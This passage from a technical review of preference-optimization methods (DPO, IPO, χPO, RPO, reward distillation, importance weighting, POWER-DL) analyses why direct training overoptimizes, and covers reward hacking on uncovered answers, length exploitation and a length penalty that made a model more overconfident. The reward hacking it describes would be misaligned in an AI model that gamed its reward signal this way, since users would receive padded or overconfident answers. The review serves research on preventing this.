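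Conflicting labels can remove this problem. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) apply a 1957 theorem to DPO in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. In their analysis, an arrow runs from one answer to another if at least one labeler preferred the first. If every answer can be reached from every other by following arrows, DPO has exactly one optimum, which gives every answer some probability, and raising β brings that optimum closer to the reference model. This condition held for 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of human comparisons in OpenAI's CoVal dataset. It can't hold for two answers with one label, because the only arrow runs from the winner to the loser.

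The same analysis casts doubt on another example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They report that DPO favoured one of four answers even though it beat only one rival, 99% of the time, and lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. Another answer beat each of its three rivals 75% of the time. With a uniform reference model and equally many comparisons of every pair, DPO's optimum ranks answers by average win rate, so this second answer should have come first. The result probably reflects how they sampled the comparisons or trained the policy, rather than DPO's objective.

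Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that both DPO and IPO can almost always lower their loss by moving away from the reference model, even on prompts where that model already reflects human preferences proportionally, which they call ideal. They prove that no loss in a broad family containing both methods can improve a policy where the reference model is poor without making it worse where the reference model is ideal. RLHF has the same weakness by that standard, since its optimum also departs from the reference model whenever two answers to a prompt have different rewards. Their result is therefore a reason to want a better objective, but it doesn't favor PPO.

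IPO also does nothing about answers outside the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss controls only the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair, not either probability itself. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which uses IPO for safety training, says IPO resolves DPO's over-optimization because bounded preferences can't overwhelm the KL term. That is a fair description of IPO's objective, but its loss on a dataset controls much less.

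Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede in an appendix that the IPO loss can fail to determine the probability of an answer no pair covers. In their example, the reference model gives three answers equal probability, but the data compare only the first two. If β is 1 and the first answer always wins, every policy that makes it 1.65 times as likely as the second has a loss of zero, whether the third answer has a probability of 1% or 99%.

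### PPO's exploits also minimize the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach through a reward model fitted to the preference pairs also minimizes the DPO loss on those pairs. This includes policies that exploit the reward model's mistakes on answers the pairs don't cover.

The proof starts from the implicit reward that every policy defines. A policy's DPO loss equals the loss of a reward model with the same scores, so the lowest possible DPO loss can't be below the lowest possible reward-model loss.

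Next, let r be a reward model that reaches the lowest loss. Its optimal policy is π_ref × exp(r/β)/Z. This policy's implicit reward differs from r only by β ln Z, which cancels within each pair, so its DPO loss is as low as the reward model's loss. The two minimums are therefore equal. If PPO optimizes fully, it arrives at exactly this policy, so its solution also minimizes the DPO loss.

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are equally likely under the reference model, and β is 1. Labelers compare only A and B and prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. One reward model scores the answers 1, 0 and 0, and its optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Another reward model fits the pairs just as well but scores C at 5 by accident. Its optimal policy puts 98% of the probability on C. Both policies make A 2.7 times as likely as B, so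 both have an average DPO loss of 0.58, the lowest possible. The DPO loss therefore doesn't rule out the second policy, even if C is a terrible answer.

Xu and colleagues also claim that DPO has minimizers that PPO can't reach. Their counterexample has three answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison, in which the first beats the second. If a policy gives those two answers probabilities a and b, its DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss while giving 90% of the probability to the third answer, which the comparison doesn't cover. PPO can't produce this policy because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third answer at zero. PPO would produce 1, 0 and 0.

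This half of the theorem depends on the third answer having a reference probability of zero, but language models give every string of tokens some probability, however small. If that probability were one in a thousand and β were 0.1, a reward score about 0.84 points above the first answer's would be enough to make the third answer nine times as likely as the first at the RLHF optimum. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove more generally in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that RLHF and DPO have the same optima, however few answers the pairs cover, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the policy can represent the best solution.

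The theorem's conclusion that DPO inherits PPO's exploits holds up, but its claim that DPO has more of them is weaker. DPO and RLHF may still reach different optima in training, because DPO relies on the policy's extrapolations and RLHF relies on the reward model's.

### How many policies share the lowest loss

In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to show how large this freedom is. They represent each comparison as a vector with one entry for every possible combination of a prompt and an answer. The winner's entry is +1, the loser's is −1 and all others are 0. The policy is also represented as a vector, whose entries are the log-ratios ln(π/π_ref). The loss depends on the policy only through the dot product of this vector with each comparison vector, which is the margin h.

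There are far more entries than comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, while Rafailov and colleagues' summarization dataset has about 92,000 pairs. The matrix of comparisons is therefore rank-deficient, so the policy can change in a huge number of directions without affecting any margin.

Their proposition, adapted from work by Hejna and colleagues, gives two conditions under which infinitely many policies minimize the loss while putting probability on answers outside the data. First, it must be possible to change the log-probabilities of answers in the data without changing any margin. Second, every prompt must have at least one answer outside the data. The proof starts with one minimizer and lowers the log-probabilities of some covered answers without changing any margin. The probabilities then add up to less than one,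 and uncovered answers take up the remainder.

The first condition holds for any pair, because lowering both answers' log-probabilities by the same amount leaves their margin unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition harder to meet, and satisfy it with conflicting labels. Those labels matter instead because they give DPO a minimum at finite margins.

In their example, the data contain one vote for y₁ over y₂ and one for the reverse, and a third answer appears in no comparison. They list the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as minimizers. The second is only a limit of minimizers, because the log-ratio between two zero probabilities is undefined. But (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) is an exact minimizer, and it is almost as bad if the third answer is poor.

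Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyze unanimous labels and uncovered answers together. They assume that every answer appears in only one pair, with one label, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the dispreferred answers' probabilities go to zero while each preferred answer keeps some probability, however tiny. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. β may slow the optimizer's approach to such a solution, but it can't change which policies are solutions. The first assumption is close to how developers collect preference data, but the second doesn't hold for language models, which share parameters across answers.

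*C2-DPO* (2025) explains the cause more simply, as training having to determine two probabilities for each pair when the loss supplies only one constraint. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination and trace it to the regularizer in their decomposition. The regularizer would hold the whole policy near the reference model if it covered every possible answer. But DPO computes it only on the pairs in the dataset, where it affects only the ratio between the two probabilities in each pair.

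They prove that if the regularizer covers all answers and an optimum exists, training changes the probability of every unlabelled answer by the same factor relative to the reference, so it can't favour one over another. The full regularizer is impossible to compute for a language model because it sums over every possible answer.

### Whether training reaches the bad solutions

None of these proofs shows that DPO training reaches a bad solution. Training starts from the reference model and follows the gradient, so it will reach only some of the policies that minimize the loss.

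The simplest case is a lookup table, which stores a separate number, or logit, for each answer and turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and normalizing. The DPO gradient raises the preferred answer's logit, lowers the dispreferred one's by the same amount, and doesn't change the others. If three answers start out equally likely, raising the winner's logit by 1 and lowering the loser's by 1 gives them probabilities of 0.665 and 0.090, while the uncovered answer's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.245. If training continues, the uncovered answer's probability approaches zero, and the policy ends up where PPO would in Xu and colleagues' counterexample. The solution that puts 90% on the uncovered answer still has the lowest possible loss, but training from this starting point never approaches it.

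The result changes if the loser starts out much more likely than the winner. Suppose the winner starts at 1%, the loser at 50%, and the uncovered answers together at 49%. After the same change in logits, the winner has 4%, the loser 26% and the uncovered answers 70%. The loser fell by 24 points and the winner rose by only 3, so the other 21 went to the uncovered answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that probability can flow to answers outside the pair, especially those that were already likely. In a lookup table this is temporary, because the winner eventually overtakes everything else, but a run that stops early could still leave the uncovered answers more likely than when it began.

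A language model's answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one answer can raise or lower the probability of others that no label mentions. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, using small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. The correct answer to each prompt was known, and the preference data covered only some of the answers. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the correct policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

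The experiment shows that gradient training can increase the probability of an answer without any evidence in its favour. It is weaker evidence that PPO has a general advantage, because the KL penalty can limit the effect of a modest scoring error, but a large enough error would overcome the penalty, as happens when C scores 5 in the three-answer example.

Rafailov and colleagues designed a toy problem that is a little closer to writing text. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. It makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, so there are 27 possible sequences. They gave it supervised fine-tuning on three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC (a margin-based direct method) at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

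All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the training data, often onto just a few. The probabilities of the sequences in the preference pair could also fall sharply. IPO's fixed target didn't prevent this, which is consistent with the target controlling only a ratio. The results were noisy. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and the distribution differed across three repetitions. One would expect such variation if the loss allows many solutions and chance helps select among them. But Rafailov and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the lack of data by using just one preference, and they compared only direct methods, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF would have done better.

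A language model almost never repeats an answer from its preference data word for word, so nearly all its probability lies outside the data both before and after DPO training. This isn't a fault in itself, and Rafailov and colleagues accept that some extrapolation may be necessary to reach the best policy. The danger is that the loss doesn't distinguish a shift toward good new answers from a shift toward bad ones. Whether a real model shifts in the right direction depends on how it generalizes, which these proofs don't address.

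### Reward hacking from sampling noise

Even an answer that appears in the data can have too few labels to be judged reliably. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that this causes in offline training, where the dataset is fixed. Both can affect explicit and implicit rewards.

Type I reward hacking occurs when a poor answer with little coverage happens to look better than it is, and training gives it too much probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose true reward is one point lower than another's still wins 27% of comparisons between them. If the dataset compares them only once, training has a 27% chance of promoting the worse answer.

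Type II reward hacking occurs when a good answer with little coverage in the data looks worse than it is, and training makes the policy worse than the reference model it started from. For example, the reference model may already favour an excellent answer that appears in the data once and happens to lose that comparison. Training then lowers that answer's probability, which should have stayed the same.

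Either type can occur even if labelers have no systematic bias. Collecting more labels for the same answers would reduce both, but would not remove a consistent preference for padded answers.

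## Overoptimization measured in direct methods, and penalties that reduce it

The proofs about uncovered answers show that direct training can go wrong, but not how often it does or how far a policy has to move from the reference model first. Researchers study this by plotting answer quality against that distance, as earlier work on RLHF did.

### The curve in RLHF

Asking people to judge every point on such a curve would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, and the gold model scored the policy's answers. Because the gold model defines true quality in this setup,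 its scores show when training against the proxy starts to make the answers worse.

The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. This formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − b ln d)

R is the gold reward gained since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and b come from fitting the curve. (Gao and colleagues write β for b, but this β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.)

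The slope of the curve is α − b − b ln d, which is zero at

d = exp(α/b − 1)

This is the peak, where the gain equals b × d. The gain falls back to zero at exp(α/b), which is e (about 2.7) times as far from the start. If α is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold reward peaks at a distance of 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20) with a gain of 1.8. By a distance of 12.2 (a KL divergence of about 148), the policy is no better than when it started. The same α fitted proxies of every size, but b was smaller for larger proxies, so their peak is higher and further out. The formula can't hold very close to the start, since it implies an infinite slope there.

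Gao and colleagues' results on the KL penalty also matter for direct methods. When they varied the penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, has a KL divergence of only 5.9 when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence for a similar improvement. So DPO and PPO policies with the same KL divergence haven't necessarily been optimized by the same amount.

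### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) plotted this curve for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. Every model went through SFT and then trained for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the paper used the win rate in place of the gold reward. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the shape of the curves is more reliable than any single point.

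With all three methods, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference model and then fell as it moved further. Under loose KL limits, most runs did best after only 25% of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. Training had not yet repeated any pairs, so the decline isn't the kind of overfitting in which a model memorizes examples it has seen many times.

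The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and started to overoptimize almost immediately. Larger models did better. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This partly supports the argument that a fixed target for the margin restrains the policy. But IPO also ended up closer to the reference model at the same β, so its advantage may come partly from a tighter limit on drift.

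Gao's formula fitted the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, did about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow the same law as in reinforcement learning. Gao's formula must also fail at large distances, where it gives win rates below zero, which are impossible.

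The usual training statistics don't reveal when the win rate peaks. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward (how often it ranks a pair correctly) had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss didn't predict the win rate any better. Finding the peak requires generating answers at several checkpoints and judging them.

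Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small β does more damage. One can read a DPO model's next-token scores as estimates of how good the rest of the answer will be. Then the value of a half-written answer is a soft maximum of the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never follow it in the training data. Suppose the reference model gives two next tokens equal probability, and the policy assigns one a value of 1 and the other a mistaken value of 2. The soft maximum is 1.62 when β is 1 and 1.93 when β is 0.1, so a smaller β passes more of the error back to earlier tokens. The same problem occurs in other kinds of offline reinforcement learning, but Rafailov and colleagues didn't test whether it causes the decline they measured.

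Their experiments used only small models because, they say, they lacked the computing power for larger ones. They found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with another small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 is a less certain standard than Gao's gold model, because it didn't produce the preference labels and may have biases of its own.

More importantly, none of the runs used PPO, so the resemblance to reinforcement learning is between two studies with different tasks, models and measures of quality. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, cite experiments by Tang and colleagues that did compare the two approaches. Methods that sampled new answers during training also overoptimized, but they lost less quality than methods using a fixed dataset. By this account,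 neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference, which is evidence against attributing the decline entirely to missing answers.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint, so a new loss function should improve on that to be worth adopting. Most proposals use pessimism, which means treating answers as worse than they look when the data contain little evidence about them.

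Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that overoptimization happens at least partly because algorithms make poor use of preference data, so a lack of information in the data can't fully explain it. They attribute this poor use to KL divergence, which they argue grows too slowly to keep a policy near the answers the data cover.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to one half. The KL divergence is only about 6.2. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.62 points, so overestimating that answer's reward by 1.3 points would outweigh it. The chi-squared divergence instead depends on the average ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, which is about 250,000 here, and the penalty would be about 12,500 points.

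The average ratio matters because a reward learned from the reference model's answers is accurate mainly on those answers. If the policy makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, any error in that answer's reward counts 1,000 times as much. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence limits how much a policy's drift from the reference model can magnify such errors.

Their method, χPO, needs only a small change to DPO. With z for the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, it replaces ln z in the DPO loss with z + ln z:

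χPO loss = −ln σ(β[z_w + ln z_w] − β[z_l + ln z_l])

χPO also clips the difference between the two scores. The new z term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the ln z term comes from a KL penalty that the derivation still needs. If β is 0.1 and an extremely rare answer has a reward one point above all the others, DPO's optimal policy makes that answer about 22,000 times more likely, while χPO's makes it only about 9 times more likely.

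Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four answers. The data say nothing about B or C, and two reward functions fit equally well. One gives B a reward of 1, and the other gives that reward to C. Suppose B is truly the good answer but training settles on the other function. With β at 0.1, the resulting policies are:

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
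|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 1% | 2% |

DPO's average true reward drops from 0.30 to 0.03, while χPO's rises to 0.36. Neither method can identify B as best, but χPO still benefits from the information that A is decent. Raising β would make DPO safer, but DPO would then learn little from the pairs. Rashidinejad and Tian object that the example changes the probabilities of answers for which there is no data, which gradient training wouldn't do if each answer had its own parameter. This objection is weaker for a language model because its answers share parameters.

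χPO's guarantee compares its policy with any other policy one might choose. The shortfall in reward shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, and it depends on how well the data cover that other policy. DPO's guarantee depends on how well they cover the worst-covered policy the model could express. For χPO's guarantee to hold, the answers must come from the reference model, the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy must be able to represent the best solution. If preferences can run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee of this kind.

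They tested χPO against DPO on Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs:

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The DPO column is independent confirmation that direct training can make a model worse. With β at 0.05, χPO postpones the decline, but its win rate still falls by 8.5 points between the first and fourth epochs. With β at 0.005, it shows no clear decline over four epochs. From the theory, one would expect the opposite, since a smaller β leaves the policy freer to overoptimize. However, the theoretical guarantee applies to the policy with the lowest loss on a given dataset and doesn't cover the effect of repeated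 passes through it.

χPO's best result is also only 0.7 points above DPO's, well within the error of either figure. A developer who stopped DPO after one epoch at the usual β would have lost almost nothing. χPO's advantage in this experiment is that a poor choice of β or training time does much less harm.

### Adding an imitation term

Another remedy is to combine the DPO loss with an SFT loss on the preferred answers. Developers had tried such combinations before Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical reason for them in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*.

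The analysis begins with a game between a policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function. The adversary looks for a function that fits the preference pairs but gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. A policy can't win by relying on an answer whose high reward isn't supported by the pairs, because the adversary can lower that reward without fitting the pairs any worse.

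Solving the game directly would be impractical. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the adversary can choose first and the policy can then respond with the best policy for that reward. The formula for that policy is the one behind DPO, and the value it achieves is β ln Z(x). With η as the weight on the policy's advantage, the adversary now minimizes

η × [β ln Z(x) − r(x, y_w)] + loss on the preference pairs

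Replacing r(x, y_w) with β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] + β ln Z(x) cancels Z and leaves −β ln π(y_w|x) plus a constant. This is an ordinary SFT loss, so the game reduces to a method they call regularized preference optimization (RPO):

RPO loss = DPO loss − ηβ ln π_θ(y_w|x)

Adding an SFT loss can separate policies that have the same DPO loss. In Xu and colleagues' counterexample, one policy gives the preferred answer all the probability, while another gives it 10% and puts the remaining 90% on an answer that isn't in the preference data. Both have a DPO loss of zero, but the SFT loss is zero for the first policy and 2.3 for the second. Changing β couldn't separate them, because β changes the size of each DPO update on a pair but not its direction.

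The guarantee is similar to χPO's, but it depends on switching the order of play. This requires the set of possible reward functions to satisfy a condition close to convexity, roughly that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Huang and colleagues argue that language models don't satisfy this condition, and prove that without it, DPO with an SFT term can still overoptimize. ORPO also includes an SFT term, but Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't carry over to it directly because the cancellation relies on DPO's implicit reward, which ORPO doesn't use.

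Liu and colleagues trained each of two 7-billion-parameter chat models with both RPO and DPO. On 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 chose RPO's answers over DPO's 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. With so few prompts, chance could explain either result. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates for the first model were 23.3% with RPO and 21.2% with DPO. For the second, they were 15.5% and 15.4%.

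They also say that RPO alleviates overoptimization, but their evidence is that preferred answers kept a higher probability during training. The SFT term raises that probability by design. To show that RPO prevents a decline in quality, they would need to compare win rates as training continued.

### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model without bringing back reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward model r to the preference pairs. They then train the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards for two answers matches the gap in r:

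distillation loss = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β ln[π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β ln[π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])²

In distillation, a reward model scores each training answer once, before policy training begins. These scores set a finite target for the gap in likelihood between two answers, which DPO can keep widening forever. If the reward model scores one answer 0.5 points higher and β is 0.1, the policy should multiply the odds of that answer over the other by about 150, and going further raises the loss. IPO also sets a finite target but uses the same one for every pair, while distillation can set a small gap for two similar answers and a large one when one answer is an obvious mistake. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy.

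If r is the true reward and the training pairs cover every possible answer, minimizing the loss gives the optimal RLHF policy. No real dataset comes close to that coverage, so distillation solves the problem of unlimited margins more fully than that of uncovered answers. The policy also learns the reward model's mistakes.

To deal with those mistakes, Fisch and colleagues use several reward models and look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one. In practice, each update uses the reward model that best fits the current policy, along with a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This penalty reverses the order of the two models in the usual KL penalty, so it averages over the reference model's answers and increases when the policy makes those answers less likely.

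In their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues used a reward model in place of human labelers on the summarization data. They chose 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, creating a false link between length and quality. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and using five reward models generally worked best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the reversed KL penalty to DPO without distillation did not improve on the distillation methods, so the finite targets seem to matter more.

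The five reward models worked well partly because Fisch and colleagues knew what the dataset's bias was. They trained each model on a subset with a different preference for length, and the policy often matched one whose bias was the opposite of the dataset's. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model gave no improvement. A developer who doesn't know which feature is misleading the labelers would find it much harder to build a useful set of reward models.

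On ordinary helpfulness data, the gains were small. The ensemble method beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%, with the rest tied. In the summarization experiment, Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose each method's β and best checkpoint. This compares the methods fairly at their best but hides any later decline, so we can't tell from the results whether distillation removes that decline.

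### Reweighting the pairs

Nguyen and colleagues trace the decline to a regularizer that weakens as training goes on. For small values of the log-ratio margin h, the DPO loss is approximately

0.69 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The last term, the regularizer, works like a KL penalty if the answers come from the current policy, because the average gradient of h² then points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. In DPO, however, the answers stay fixed while the policy changes. The term then restrains the policy only on those fixed answers, and it can even push probability toward answers outside the data.

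One solution is to generate new answers during training, but that is expensive and requires someone or something to label them. Nguyen and colleagues instead use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution with samples from another. They multiply the loss on each pair by

w = [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce get more weight. If both answers fall to a tenth of their original probability, the pair's weight falls to 0.01 and it almost stops affecting training. This could limit how far a pair can push the policy away from both answers.

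On average, the weighted loss equals the loss from training on fresh answers, provided the policy and the reference model can produce the same set of answers. But that average includes very rare answers with enormous weights. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, so the average is no longer exactly right. Weighting also cannot make up for answers missing from the dataset.

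In a toy problem with four answers, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the true KL divergence when β was large. As β shrank, the unweighted gradient diverged from the KL gradient and sometimes pointed in the opposite direction, while the weighted one stayed close. In language models, the paper reports that weighting reduces overoptimization, especially at small β, and works better than other regularized methods. The theory gives no reason to expect weighting to eliminate overoptimization.

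### POWER-DL and the limits of staying close

The methods above mostly try to keep the policy close to the reference model or to the preferred answers. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that staying close to the reference model doesn't always prevent Type I reward hacking, in which a poor answer wins by chance. It can affect DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO even when the data cover the best answer well and the best policy is near the reference model. In their three-answer example, this happens with at least 10% probability and lowers the reward by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

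The result for χPO doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, because the dataset in this example doesn't come from the reference model. However, developers often train on answers that other models wrote, so the guarantee may not apply in practice. DPO with an SFT term isn't listed among the methods that fail this way. But a second proof shows that, even when the reference model is as good as possible, all five methods are prone to Type II reward hacking, in which a good answer loses by chance.

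POWER-DL has a separate defence against each failure. Its first part, POWER, looks for a policy that does well under an unfavourable but plausible reward function, as in Liu and colleagues' game. It combines this with weighted entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across answers, counting some answers more than others. POWER's guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that the dataset covers, even if that best policy is far from the reference model. POWER can therefore learn from well-covered answers that a penalty on distance from the reference model would discourage.

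The second part, dynamic labels, protects a good starting model by adjusting the preference labels during training so that unreliable comparisons have less and less effect on the policy. A correct label on a rarely seen answer would presumably lose influence too, so a developer has to balance learning from the data against preserving what the model already does well.

POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. These are the largest gains across several settings, and they are little evidence of what happens if training continues past the best checkpoint. Scores on grade-school mathematics problems held steady or improved with POWER-DL, while DPO and SimPO sometimes lowered them sharply.

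## Length, wording and how the implicit reward judges new answers

Drift penalties limit how far a policy moves from the reference model, but they don't determine which features of the preferred answers it learns. Length is the easiest of these features to measure, and DPO exaggerates it.

### Answers that outgrow the data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on two human preference datasets, one of dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. The answers labelers preferred were on average only about 5% longer than the ones they rejected in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. The trained models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. RLHF also lengthens answers far more than the length difference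 in its preference pairs would suggest.

A small bias might grow partly because the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token. If training makes each token 1% more likely than under the reference model, a 50-token answer gains about 0.5β and a 200-token answer gains about 2β. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length, so the labels aren't the only source of the problem. It proposes a variant that separates the effect of verbosity from the rest of the likelihood. This variant produced answers that were 10–40% shorter and improved performance.

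Park and colleagues blame how the implicit reward extrapolates. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variation on answers that the DPO models wrote themselves. A developer who checked the reward for length bias only on the dataset's answers would have found almost none.

Some of that correlation would appear without any bias, though. When a policy scores its own answers, the average log-ratio per token is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The reward for a longer answer sums more of these log-ratios. If the average is 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer scores about 5β and a 200-token answer about 10β, whatever their quality. The doubling in length is better evidence than the correlation that DPO exploits length.

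In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for three model sizes. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more under a tight KL limit than under a loose one. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest features available. The smallest model also drifted furthest from its starting point, which would strengthen the automatic correlation, so the effect of size may be partly an artefact. The effect of the KL limit is harder to explain this way, because less drift should weaken the automatic correlation.

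### What a length penalty fixes

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α points per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeat the derivation of DPO. With h as the log-ratio margin, the loss on a pair becomes

length-penalized loss = −ln σ(βh + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just started, so h is zero. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the other, the new terms add 0.5, and the weight on the update falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

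The penalty brought answers much closer to the length of the SFT model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Comparing models at equal answer length is more informative. Ordinary DPO needed a β of 0.5 to produce answers as short as those of penalized models with a much smaller β. At that length, the penalized models' win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on the summaries.

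The penalty also changed how training progressed on the dialogues. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of ordinary DPO's KL divergence and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which raises its win rate, and then fails to learn subtler features of the preferences.

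Rafailov and colleagues found that length was not the main cause of overoptimization. When they added the same penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries, its win rate still rose and then fell as it drifted from the reference model, so some other feature of the preference pairs must be contributing. They think the penalty may even have made the decline worse. At small KL divergences, the penalized model also won less often than the unpenalized one.

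In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give an example of a length penalty that shortened answers but caused other problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an explicit reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and deducted points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Shorter answers leave less room for caveats, which may account for some of the added confidence.

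Their explanation is that features such as length and confidence correlate with one another and with quality, so the policy can still exploit the others when one is suppressed. They extend the theory to implicit rewards, but the experiment used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how often this happens in DPO.

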